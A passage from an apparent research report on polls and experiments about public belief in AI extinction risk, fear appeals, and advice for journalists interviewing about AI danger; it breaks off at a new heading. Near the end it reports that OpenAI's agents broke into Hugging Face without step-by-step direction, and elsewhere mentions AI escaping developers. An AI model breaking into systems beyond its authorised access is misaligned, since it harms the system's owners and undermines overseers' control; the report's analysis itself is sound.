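| News made with AI | Morning Consult, 6 May 2026, 1,048 US adults | Whether news organisations can be trusted to use AI responsibly | "No" ahead of "yes" by 22 points |
| News about AI | CARMA, 2026, 6,300 people in 19 countries | "When forming your opinion about AI, whose voices do you trust?" | Almost half trust journalists |

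The Morning Consult question was about how organisations use AI, so the answers don't show whom people would believe about a chatbot death or a risk of extinction. AI companies did better than news organisations on this question, with "no" ahead by only 14 points, but a headline saying "Americans trust AI companies more than the press on AI" would be misleading.

General distrust of the news seems to affect what people think of AI in newsrooms. The Reuters Institute found that 57% of people who strongly trust the news think journalists always or often check AI's output before publishing it, compared with 19% of people who strongly distrust the news. General distrust may also lead people to doubt news stories about AI, but this is a guess.

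CARMA's question is better, but it covers AI as a whole. Someone might trust a journalist to review a chatbot but not to judge a warning about extinction. CARMA also interviewed only 300 or 400 people in most countries, so a national figure could easily be off by five or six percentage points.

### Worry, and how pollsters ask about it

Polls on worry about AI are much more common. *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026), a network story carried by the Arizona station KYMA, reports that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI. It appeared on 7 September, the day before Jacob Coxon resigned, so his interviews can't explain the result.

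Pew Research Center (2026) got a lower figure in late June. It asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier. Another 9% were more excited, and 37% chose "equally concerned and excited". If that middle group had to pick a side and half picked concern, the total would be about 70%, so the two polls may differ mostly because they offered different answers.

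An earlier NBC News poll, which Angelo (2026) describes in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, found that 46% of 1,000 registered voters felt negative about AI in late February and early March, and 26% felt positive. NBC asked a different question of a different group, so these figures don't show that worry rose from 46% to 70% in six months.

Wording matters even more when the subject is extinction. Three news reports from 16 to 18 September seem to describe the same poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams described the result as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026), who names Politico as the pollster, used a stronger word in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified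 of AI*, but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

Lakshya Jain's poll for the magazine The Argument, which he discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), asked whether extinction was likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that it could happen.

| Poll of Americans | What people agreed with | Share |
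|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 6 May 2026 | There is "a real risk" that AI companies' products will end human civilisation | 20% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Poll in Common Dreams, September 2026 | AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

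The two high figures came after Coxon's resignation, and people may have become more worried by then. But the questions also differed. "Likely" is a much stronger claim than "could", and Morning Consult's respondents were choosing from a long list of complaints about AI companies. Quinnipiac's polling is one reason to doubt that opinion changed completely, since 53% of its respondents in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March.

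Jain's title also claims more than his numbers support. In his poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. About 2% did both, so roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, barely more than the 6% of all voters. Believing in the danger apparently did very little to make AI a political priority. But someone who puts rent and health care first may still care about AI, especially if she thinks her vote can't affect it.

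By October, many people at least wanted the government to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

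### Do people think companies exaggerate the danger?

These polls don't measure whether people believe AI companies' warnings. Landymore took the September result as a sign that Americans believed what AI leaders say about their technology, but people can be worried and distrust those leaders at the same time. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those shares total 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must be in both groups.

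No major pollster seems to have asked, before or after September, whether companies exaggerate the risk of extinction. Several questions come close:

- Laughlin reports that 33% of Americans agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the risks and limitations of their products. The list contained no statement about exaggerating danger, so people who suspect "doom trolling" had nothing to tick.
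- In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. People who believe this could suspect the companies of either hiding the danger or exaggerating it.
- Sanchis reports that nearly six in ten people thought companies exaggerated their use of AI. That is a complaint about advertising, such as an "AI-powered" toothbrush, and has nothing to do with extinction.

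The Morning Consult answers are mild evidence against the idea that most people see the warnings as marketing, since a third of Americans had the opposite complaint, that the companies were hiding the danger. But Morning Consult ran that poll in May, four months before the heads of the largest companies joined calls for a slowdown. Some of the people who had that complaint may have found the executives' change of tone suspicious.

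### Whom people trust to speak about AI

Academics were the most trusted voices on AI in the 19 countries CARMA studied, while chief executives were among the least trusted. Yet in the 6,006 articles CARMA examined from the first half of 2026, chief executives made up 30% of the main commentators and academics 14%. An editor who wants readers to believe a story about AI could start by quoting more academics and fewer chief executives.

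Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, commissioned the survey. Respondents most often named university researchers and international bodies, followed by researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, rising to 29% among conservatives and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. So some of the most worried people are the hardest for any speaker to reach, even one who agrees with them.

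Trust in government is low too. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* found in September that fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies. In CBS's May poll of 2,064 adults, most respondents doubted that the government would make sure AI is used properly, though Republicans were divided.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. The share who rated AI as highly risky for society was nearly the same among Republicans (47%), Democrats (49%) and independents (50%), but the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A scientist's warning may therefore divide an audience that had agreed about the risk.

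Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest figures. This is stronger evidence of change than a comparison between different pollsters' questions. It doesn't contradict Eom and colleagues, who asked about risk in general almost a year earlier.

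Trust in AI brands shows a similar split. In March and April 2026, Morning Consult found that average net trust in ten leading brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) was about 19 among Republicans and 11 among Democrats. But in Gallup's 2025 poll, 51% of Democrats trusted the mass media, compared with 8% of Republicans. If these attitudes carry over to AI coverage, a Republican viewer would be more likely to doubt the reporter and a Democrat to doubt the company. Nobody seems to have tested this, and there is some evidence against it. In a study described by ScienceBlog, the media that people followed predicted their views of AI much less well than their views of climate science.

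Differences between countries are even larger. Morning Consult's trust score for ChatGPT is 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Sanchis also cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which 89% of Indians trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. Warnings that sound plausible to a Canadian audience may meet more resistance in India, where people trust both ChatGPT and the government regulating it. But these figures don't measure what Indians think of journalists who criticise either one.

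### Can alarming news about AI reduce trust in journalism?

Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, expected such news to have the opposite effect. They started from truth-default theory, which holds that people normally accept what others tell them until something makes them suspicious. They reasoned that a news story about AI-generated fakes could make readers suspicious and unsure what was real. Because uncertainty is unpleasant, readers would then turn to journalists, who check their facts.

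The researchers tested this on 658 Dutch adults in June 2023. Each person read one of six short articles, made to look like the popular news site Nu.nl. Five were about generative AI and its potential for disinformation:

- a neutral description
- an alarmist version
- a version about what society could lose
- a version about what it could gain
- a version that played the threat down

The control group read about older workers. Participants then looked at four captioned news pictures, two of them AI-generated, and rated how sure they were that each was real or fake. Finally, they answered questions about journalism.

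Both articles lowered trust instead of raising it. On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.44 points lower among readers of the alarmist article than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.75), and 0.35 points lower among readers of the article about losses (0.03 to 0.66). These drops are modest, about a third of the normal spread between participants. Readers' uncertainty about the pictures, which was supposed to drive the process, didn't increase significantly. The articles also didn't significantly change readers' cynicism about journalism, how much news they planned to follow or how much they valued fact-checking.

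The result is plausible but fragile. Dobber and colleagues compared each of five articles with the control on five measures of attitudes to journalism, making 25 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, and they found two. Both came from the two negative articles, which helps their case. But readers of those articles didn't differ significantly from readers of the neutral AI article, so the experiment can't show that the alarming tone worsened attitudes to journalism.

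The study's results may not apply to other AI news, because its articles were about convincing fakes. Such articles give readers a direct reason to doubt the next newspaper photograph they see, unlike stories about a wrongful arrest or an AI system that escapes its developers. The study also measured trust within minutes, in a country where about half the population trusts most news most of the time. Repeating it in the United States with an extinction warning, and questioning people again a month later, would show whether September's coverage could have reduced trust in journalists.

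### What comments and viral posts can show

Replies under an interview are a poor substitute for the missing studies of public opinion, because people choose whether to comment. Suppose 10% of viewers think an interview was hype, and they comment ten times as often as everyone else. They would write about 53% of the comments, and a journalist who judged the audience by those comments would conclude that most viewers thought it was hype. Comments can also understate distrust if frightened viewers are the keenest to write.

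A small group also writes most of what appears on social media. Pew found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter, now X, produced 97% of the tweets from American adults. View counts cover more people, but they don't show whether someone believed the post, laughed at it or scrolled past. X can also count the same person more than once, so Coxon's 150 million views don't mean 150 million readers.

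A columnist has a larger audience than a commenter, but a column still gives only one person's opinion. Bode's essays are good evidence that the "zero evidence" complaint exists. If thousands of people share them, that is also good evidence that it appeals to some readers. Neither the essays nor the shares can show whether 5% or 50% of the public agrees.

Comments are still useful for finding out why people object. If hundreds of viewers ask who paid for a guest's trip, an editor can find out and tell them, even if those viewers aren't typical of the public. Pollsters can also use comments to learn the words people use.

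To find out how common a complaint is, pollsters have to ask a representative sample about it. For years, Gallup has asked Americans whether the news generally exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, gets it right or underestimates it. The same question would work for AI if pollsters asked it separately about everyday harms and human extinction, since someone could think the news exaggerates one and neglects the other.

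## What do audiences believe and do after hearing about AI danger?

Polls show what people think about AI at one moment, but not whether an interview or article changed their minds. To find that out, researchers have to question the same people before and after, or compare people who saw a warning with people who didn't. Several teams have done this for AI, and in most of their studies, people who had just heard that AI could cause human extinction thought it somewhat more likely than before. Researchers know much less about whether anyone acts on a warning.

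### Real news items, tested in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants the public to know about extinction risks, ran some of the earliest tests of how media coverage of AI danger affects people's beliefs. In the first round, 500 American and Dutch adults each read or watched one published article or video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

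The Observatory ran a second round in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items. Participants gave a percentage and rated their concern from 0 to 10, both before and after their assigned item.

| Item | Rise in average estimate | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
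| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from "going rogue" | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | About 4 points | 0.9 |

Both measures rose for every item, even the Fox News video about the March 2023 briefing where Peter Doocy's question drew laughter. That video raised concern the least, so the laughter may have weakened the warning. Barten runs the Observatory, which was testing material it agrees with, so it is mildly reassuring that his own article produced one of the smallest changes in people's estimates.

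Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. After watching *The Economist*'s item, 52% of viewers added AI to their list or moved it up, compared with about 30% for the Fox News items. The Observatory suggests that people learn more from outlets they trust. But the items also differed in content, and with 50 people in each group, a gap of a few points between two items is weak evidence of a real difference.

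The main weakness of these tests is that no participants saw an unrelated item for comparison. Participants answered the same questions twice within minutes and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. People who have just read about AI and extinction also have AI in mind when they start their lists. Even so, about half the participants didn't move AI up.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports the same participants' views on a six-month pause in training the most capable models, and how likely they were to vote for one. This brings the study closer to measuring action, but no such vote has been scheduled, so participants could say yes without committing to anything.

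The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked new samples to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, without showing them anything first. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The latest survey had 300 participants from a paid online panel, so the headline's claim about "the US public" is too strong. The rise is more believable than the exact figure because the question stayed the same. The increase could come from news coverage, people's own use of AI or both.

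### An hour with Nate Soares at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, such as that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The event was much like a long interview with some challenge in it.

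*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents answered an adapted AI Impacts question about extinction by choosing one of seven ranges. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the chosen ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look like 20 points, but 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

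| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense because the arguments were new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to weigh the counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers. A separate study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave AI experts short readings on safety and found a slight shift towards concern, too small to rule out chance.

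The Harvard audience also became more confident in its estimates. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The share who agreed at all was already 93% before Soares spoke, so it had little room to rise.

The audience had chosen to come, and only half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. If people who found Soares unconvincing were less likely to complete the second survey, the results exaggerate his effect. The study had no control group, such as a similar audience at a talk on another subject, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of answering the same questions twice or wanting to please the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure. Soares also has an interest in showing that his talk works.

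### Ten months of Dutch news

Outside a study, people choose their own news and skip much of it. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of ordinary coverage in the Netherlands to see whether newspapers were driving a "moral panic", a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat.

The researchers collected 2,056 Dutch news articles from between January and October 2023 that mentioned ChatGPT, and used software to rate how positive or negative each article was about it. Over the same months, they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times. The sample they analysed shrank from 1,212 people to 750.

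The researchers estimated each panel member's exposure to ChatGPT coverage without tracking which articles she read. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week she used it by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the previous four weeks. They then added up the results and took the natural logarithm to stop heavy readers from dominating. For example, someone might read a newspaper five days a week that had published 40 such articles, and visit a news site two days a week that had published 10. Her total would be 5 × 40 + 2 × 10 = 220, which has a natural logarithm of about 5.4. To estimate exposure to good or bad news, the researchers also multiplied by each outlet's average tone.

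People with more news exposure were more likely to have heard of ChatGPT. Among people who hadn't heard of it by the previous survey, an estimated 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would learn about it by the next one, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Coverage that made ChatGPT sound powerful didn't make readers expect a larger effect on society either.

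Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a moral panic. The panel's average stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), slightly below the midpoint. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT in the news fell.

This is useful evidence against the idea that readers simply adopt their newspapers' opinions. It is weaker evidence about warnings of catastrophe, because most newspaper coverage of ChatGPT isn't about extinction. The exposure measure is also crude, since two people who open the same newspaper every day get the same score even if one reads every AI story and the other reads only the sport. Errors like this tend to hide small effects. People could also have formed opinions from television, friends or using ChatGPT themselves.

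An article's tone can affect readers' opinions when researchers make sure they read it. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, randomly gave 1,150 people in Germany a positive or a negative mock newspaper story about robots that work beside people in factories. The tone changed how risky, beneficial and valuable readers thought such robots were. Everyone read one of the two stories, so the experiment can't show which one changed people's minds. The experiment concerned accidents, jobs and workers' independence, and it measured opinions immediately after people read a few sentences. The result fits with the Hoes and Gilardi experiments, in which headlines also changed readers' ratings of AI.

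### Which warning would make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings might lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This forced participants to choose between messages, whereas they could have given them all top marks if they had rated each one separately.

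Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and extinction, and extinction came last. The abstract calls extinction the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

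Three messages can't represent everything a journalist might say on a theme. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's overall result. Better wording might also have helped an extinction message.

More seriously, the method gives only relative scores. Suppose 12% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 10% after reading about extinction. The jobs message would rank first, but a campaigner would lose few signatures by using the extinction message. If only 1% would sign after reading about extinction, the campaigner would lose most of the signatures. The ranking would be the same in both cases, and the test didn't give anyone a petition to sign. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, which give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared deeply about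 their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The paper's lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. It argues that campaigns about everyday harms could win rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that also reduce catastrophic harms. The authors therefore take extinction seriously and had no obvious reason to want everyday harms to come out ahead, though that result suits their strategy.

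They suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, that most people underestimate exponential growth, and that an AI takeover resembles nothing in anyone's own life, but they concede that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. They also point to Google searches for "AI suicide", which jumped in August 2025 after news of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. But those searches came before the warnings of September 2026, and searches are better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to act.

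### Fear, and whether anything can be done

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to get people to do something about it. Researchers have studied fear appeals for decades, mostly ones about health, and the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the best-known theory of how they work in 1992. As *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) explains, people who feel threatened are more likely to protect themselves if they also feel able to act, but may deny or avoid the message if they feel helpless.

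Researchers call feeling able to act "efficacy", and it involves two beliefs. Response efficacy is the belief that an action works, for example that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take the action, for example that one can get to a clinic and have the injection. Someone who hears Jacob Coxon warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade may have neither belief. She may not know whether a treaty would prevent this, or anything she could do to help bring one about.

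The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people, from experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014. It found an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread between individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.29 means that a random person who saw the more frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

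| Message | Effect (*d*) | Chance of outscoring someone in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 58% |
| Without a statement about efficacy | 0.21 | 56% |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 62% |

Fear messages worked a little on average even without a remedy, and adding one roughly doubled the effect. Co-author Dolores Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire" (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). This seems to conflict with the claim that frightened people usually turn away when they have no remedy. Some may, but too few to reverse the average effect. Albarracín still advised against using fear alone and recommended training people in the skills they need (Medical Xpress, *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all*, 2015).

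A stricter review, *Threatening communication* by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, gives the theory more support. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, not just intentions. It found that a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. But only six studies qualified, so this is weak evidence for a rule about all frightening messages.

The effect of a message also depends on how it describes the remedy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had a stronger effect on intentions and behaviour if they included information that the recommended action works. Including information that people were able to take the action made no difference.

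An earlier review by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues seems to contradict this. Studies that raised people's sense of risk and both efficacy beliefs had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. But Sheeran's team looked at whether people's beliefs had changed, while Bigsby and Albarracín looked at what the message contained. Both can be right if telling people "you can do this" often fails to convince them. This suggests that reporters covering AI should explain why a proposed law would reduce the danger, and not assume that "call your senator, it's easy" is enough.

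Applying this research to AI takes some guesswork. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whatever other people do. One person's phone call does almost nothing to contain a superintelligent system, so a truthful message about efficacy has to describe what many people can achieve together. The health messages also usually recommended something that experts agreed would help, while experts disagree about how to prevent an AI catastrophe and whether prevention is needed.

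Researchers have barely tested the theory on AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) used it to develop a questionnaire on how threatening people find AI, and noted that tests of Witte's model had produced no clear proof, but didn't test whether a remedy changes how people respond to a warning. No published experiment seems to have compared how many people act after a warning about AI catastrophe with how many act after the same warning and a credible remedy.

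### More worried, but no more active

Warnings about extinction raised concern in the Observatory's tests and at Harvard, but they ranked last in the message test. These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Belief in the danger | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points | Not measured | People said how likely they were to vote for a pause |
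| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Average estimate rose by 6 points | Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85% | Not measured |
| Dubèl and colleagues | Tone of the news had no detectable effect | Not measured | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Extinction ranked last of six themes as a reason to act |

A viewer might watch an interview with Hinton and raise her estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%. If then asked which message would make her write to her representative, she could still choose the one about jobs, because she knows what losing a job is like and can imagine a politician doing something about it. The extinction message would have succeeded with her by the Observatory study's measure but failed by the message test's.

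People who believe AI could cause extinction don't necessarily treat it as a top issue. Almost everyone asked at Harvard agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, but they didn't have to rank it above anything else. When Lakshya Jain's poll made voters choose their top two issues, few of those who expected extinction chose AI.

The length of the message may also matter. Participants in the message test saw a short statement about extinction alongside three competing messages, while the Harvard audience heard the argument for an hour and could ask questions. One sentence is enough to explain how AI could take someone's job, but not why an AI system would try to harm anyone. The message test is therefore better evidence about slogans and headlines than about long interviews. The Harvard survey didn't ask about action, so nobody knows whether the people who left more worried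 did more than those whose level of worry didn't change.

### An experiment on the interviewer's questions

No published study seems to have randomly varied an interviewer's questions about AI danger while keeping the guest and the facts the same. The talk-show experiment on climate policy came closest.

A television producer could run such a test fairly cheaply. One scientist would record an explanation of how people might lose control of an AI system, and an interviewer would record several sets of questions to go with it. Some viewers would hear "What worries you?" before the explanation, while others would hear "Isn't this science fiction?" Half of each group would also see the interviewer ask what could reduce the danger and the scientist answer. A control group would watch an interview on another subject.

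After an interview, researchers could check whether viewers can explain the argument, how likely they think the danger is, where they rank it among other problems, and how much they trust both speakers. They should ask again a month later.

Researchers could also measure real action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants rated a petition, exchanged two to ten messages with a chatbot, and rated the petition again. They could then sign the real petition by giving their name and email address, which the researchers passed to the petition's website. They also chose whether 25 pence went to the organisation behind the petition, another charity or neither. A study of interviews could use the same method, with petitions on both sides of the debate so that it didn't recruit for only one side.

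Such a study would need many viewers, because few people act after a single interview. If 5% of viewers signed after one version and 7% after another, researchers would need about 2,200 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The Observatory had 50 for each news item. With four versions and a control group, the study would need about 11,000 people in total.

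Keeping the scientist's answers the same would isolate the effect of the questions, but it couldn't show whether challenging a guest gets a better answer, which is the main reason to do it. Testing that would take a second experiment with live interviews. Researchers could randomly assign interviewers to ask only open questions or to press one objection, let the guests reply freely, and have specialists who don't know the study's purpose judge which answers were clearer and more accurate.

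## What should an interviewer ask?

Reporters can find plenty of published advice on covering AI, but journalism has no shared standard, as The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* noted in May 2026. Most of the advice is about products, for example how to check whether a hiring tool works. Little of it helps with questioning someone who predicts human extinction, so interviewers have to adapt it and draw on the research into wording and style.

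### What the guides agree on

The guides all warn reporters not to rely on the company that built a system. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), published two months before ChatGPT's launch, lists common ways news articles mislead readers about AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, had analysed more than 50 articles from five outlets (*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Normal Tech). One of the articles was a 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, an education product that shut down in May 2022. Almost all the feature's sources were company spokespeople, and it didn't mention how many similar products had failed.

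Aspen Digital, which gives awards for clear reporting on AI, asks in its rubric (2026) for sources outside the technology industry, such as academics or people the system affects. Some evidence supports this advice. The Objective cites a study of three large American newspapers, whose coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. But the study measured tone, not accuracy, and reporters may look for fewer outside sources when they are already writing a positive product story.

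The guides also recommend asking what a performance figure means. In a 2023 guide for the Columbia Journalism Review, Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen suggest asking whether a company tested its model on realistic cases or only on data held back from the original set, and which kind of mistake is worse. A false alarm from a cancer test leads to an unnecessary check-up, while a missed tumour may be fatal. Their best example is a sepsis prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021 and found that it worked much worse than advertised.

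Most guides add some version of the question "who gains and who loses?" The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, included this among its basic questions in August 2023 (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). Garance Burke, who led the work on AP's rules, told the Reuters Institute that reporters don't need to be engineers to get answers (*Focus on the humans, not the robots*, 2023). They can look for a government contract, or talk to someone who deployed a tool and has misgivings about it.

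Journalists' own lists of neglected questions are similar. Marisa Porto told Straight Arrow that reporters should ask whether a product solves a problem and what its trade-offs are. At a convention of Black journalists in August 2026, Stephanie Sugars of the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker said reporters should examine how police departments and hospitals use AI. She also said a story can begin with a patient or a worker instead of an explanation of the technology (Bangura and Coburn, 2026, *As AI advances, journalists face hard questions to ask big tech*). Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *Six AI Questions I Want Answered in 2026*, wanted to know what is in the training data, which the companies won't reveal.

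The largest training effort is probably the Pulitzer Center's *AI Spotlight Series*, which has taught nearly 3,000 journalists since 2024 and aims to avoid "both hype and unnecessary alarmism". It includes a lesson for editors on what to ask reporters who pitch AI stories. The Pulitzer Center (2025) reports that 92% of editors who took part agreed the course had made them better able to oversee AI technologies. But people tend to think well of a course they have just given up time for, and nobody seems to have compared participants' articles from before and after. Knowing the advice also doesn't prevent every error. Karen Hao, who led the design of the series, later published the mistaken water figure for Cerrillos.

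### Where they disagree

Sources disagree most sharply about how much attention to give the future. AP tells reporters to avoid "focusing entirely on far-off futures" at the expense of current concerns. Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that stories about AI wiping out humanity overshadow problems such as bias, although Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in the public when they ran experiments with headlines.

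Shakeel Hashim, who works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, fears the opposite mistake. Transformer's *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously* excerpts his essay for Nieman Lab's 2025 predictions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly everything a person can. Hashim compares journalists who scoff at it to those who failed to take climate change seriously after the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about it in 1988.

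His comparison is a good argument for covering AGI, because a reporter who dismisses it as marketing will be unprepared if the companies succeed. The comparison is less useful for covering extinction, because climate scientists came to agree about warming as they measured it, while AI researchers remain divided on extinction and have nothing comparable to measure. AP's word "entirely" allows for Hashim's view, since a newsroom can interview worried researchers and also investigate wrongful arrests.

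The guides also differ on whether an AI system can be said to act. In 2022 Kapoor and Narayanan called it a pitfall to describe AI systems as acting without human supervision. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that in May 2026 AP added an entry on the "AI agent", a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution. The older advice is partly out of date, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing each step. But Aspen Digital's advice to name the people who made the decisions still helps. An interviewer who asks "Why did the AI decide to escape?" leaves those people out and assumes the AI had a motive. Asking "What did OpenAI's staff tell the agents to do, and what did the agents do next?" covers both the staff and the software.

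Journalists also disagree about how far to trust the people who build AI. Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for *The Atlantic*, told The Objective that when Dario Amodei predicts the loss of half of white-collar jobs, "he believes that", though he may be wrong. The writer Ed Zitron replied that AI companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". These views are compatible, because a sincere person can have a strong incentive to believe something. An interviewer can accept that Amodei means what he predicts and still ask him for the evidence. The AP Stylebook's *AI* entry similarly tells reporters to consider the source's motivations when they cover claims about AGI.

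### Questions, messages and the guest's side

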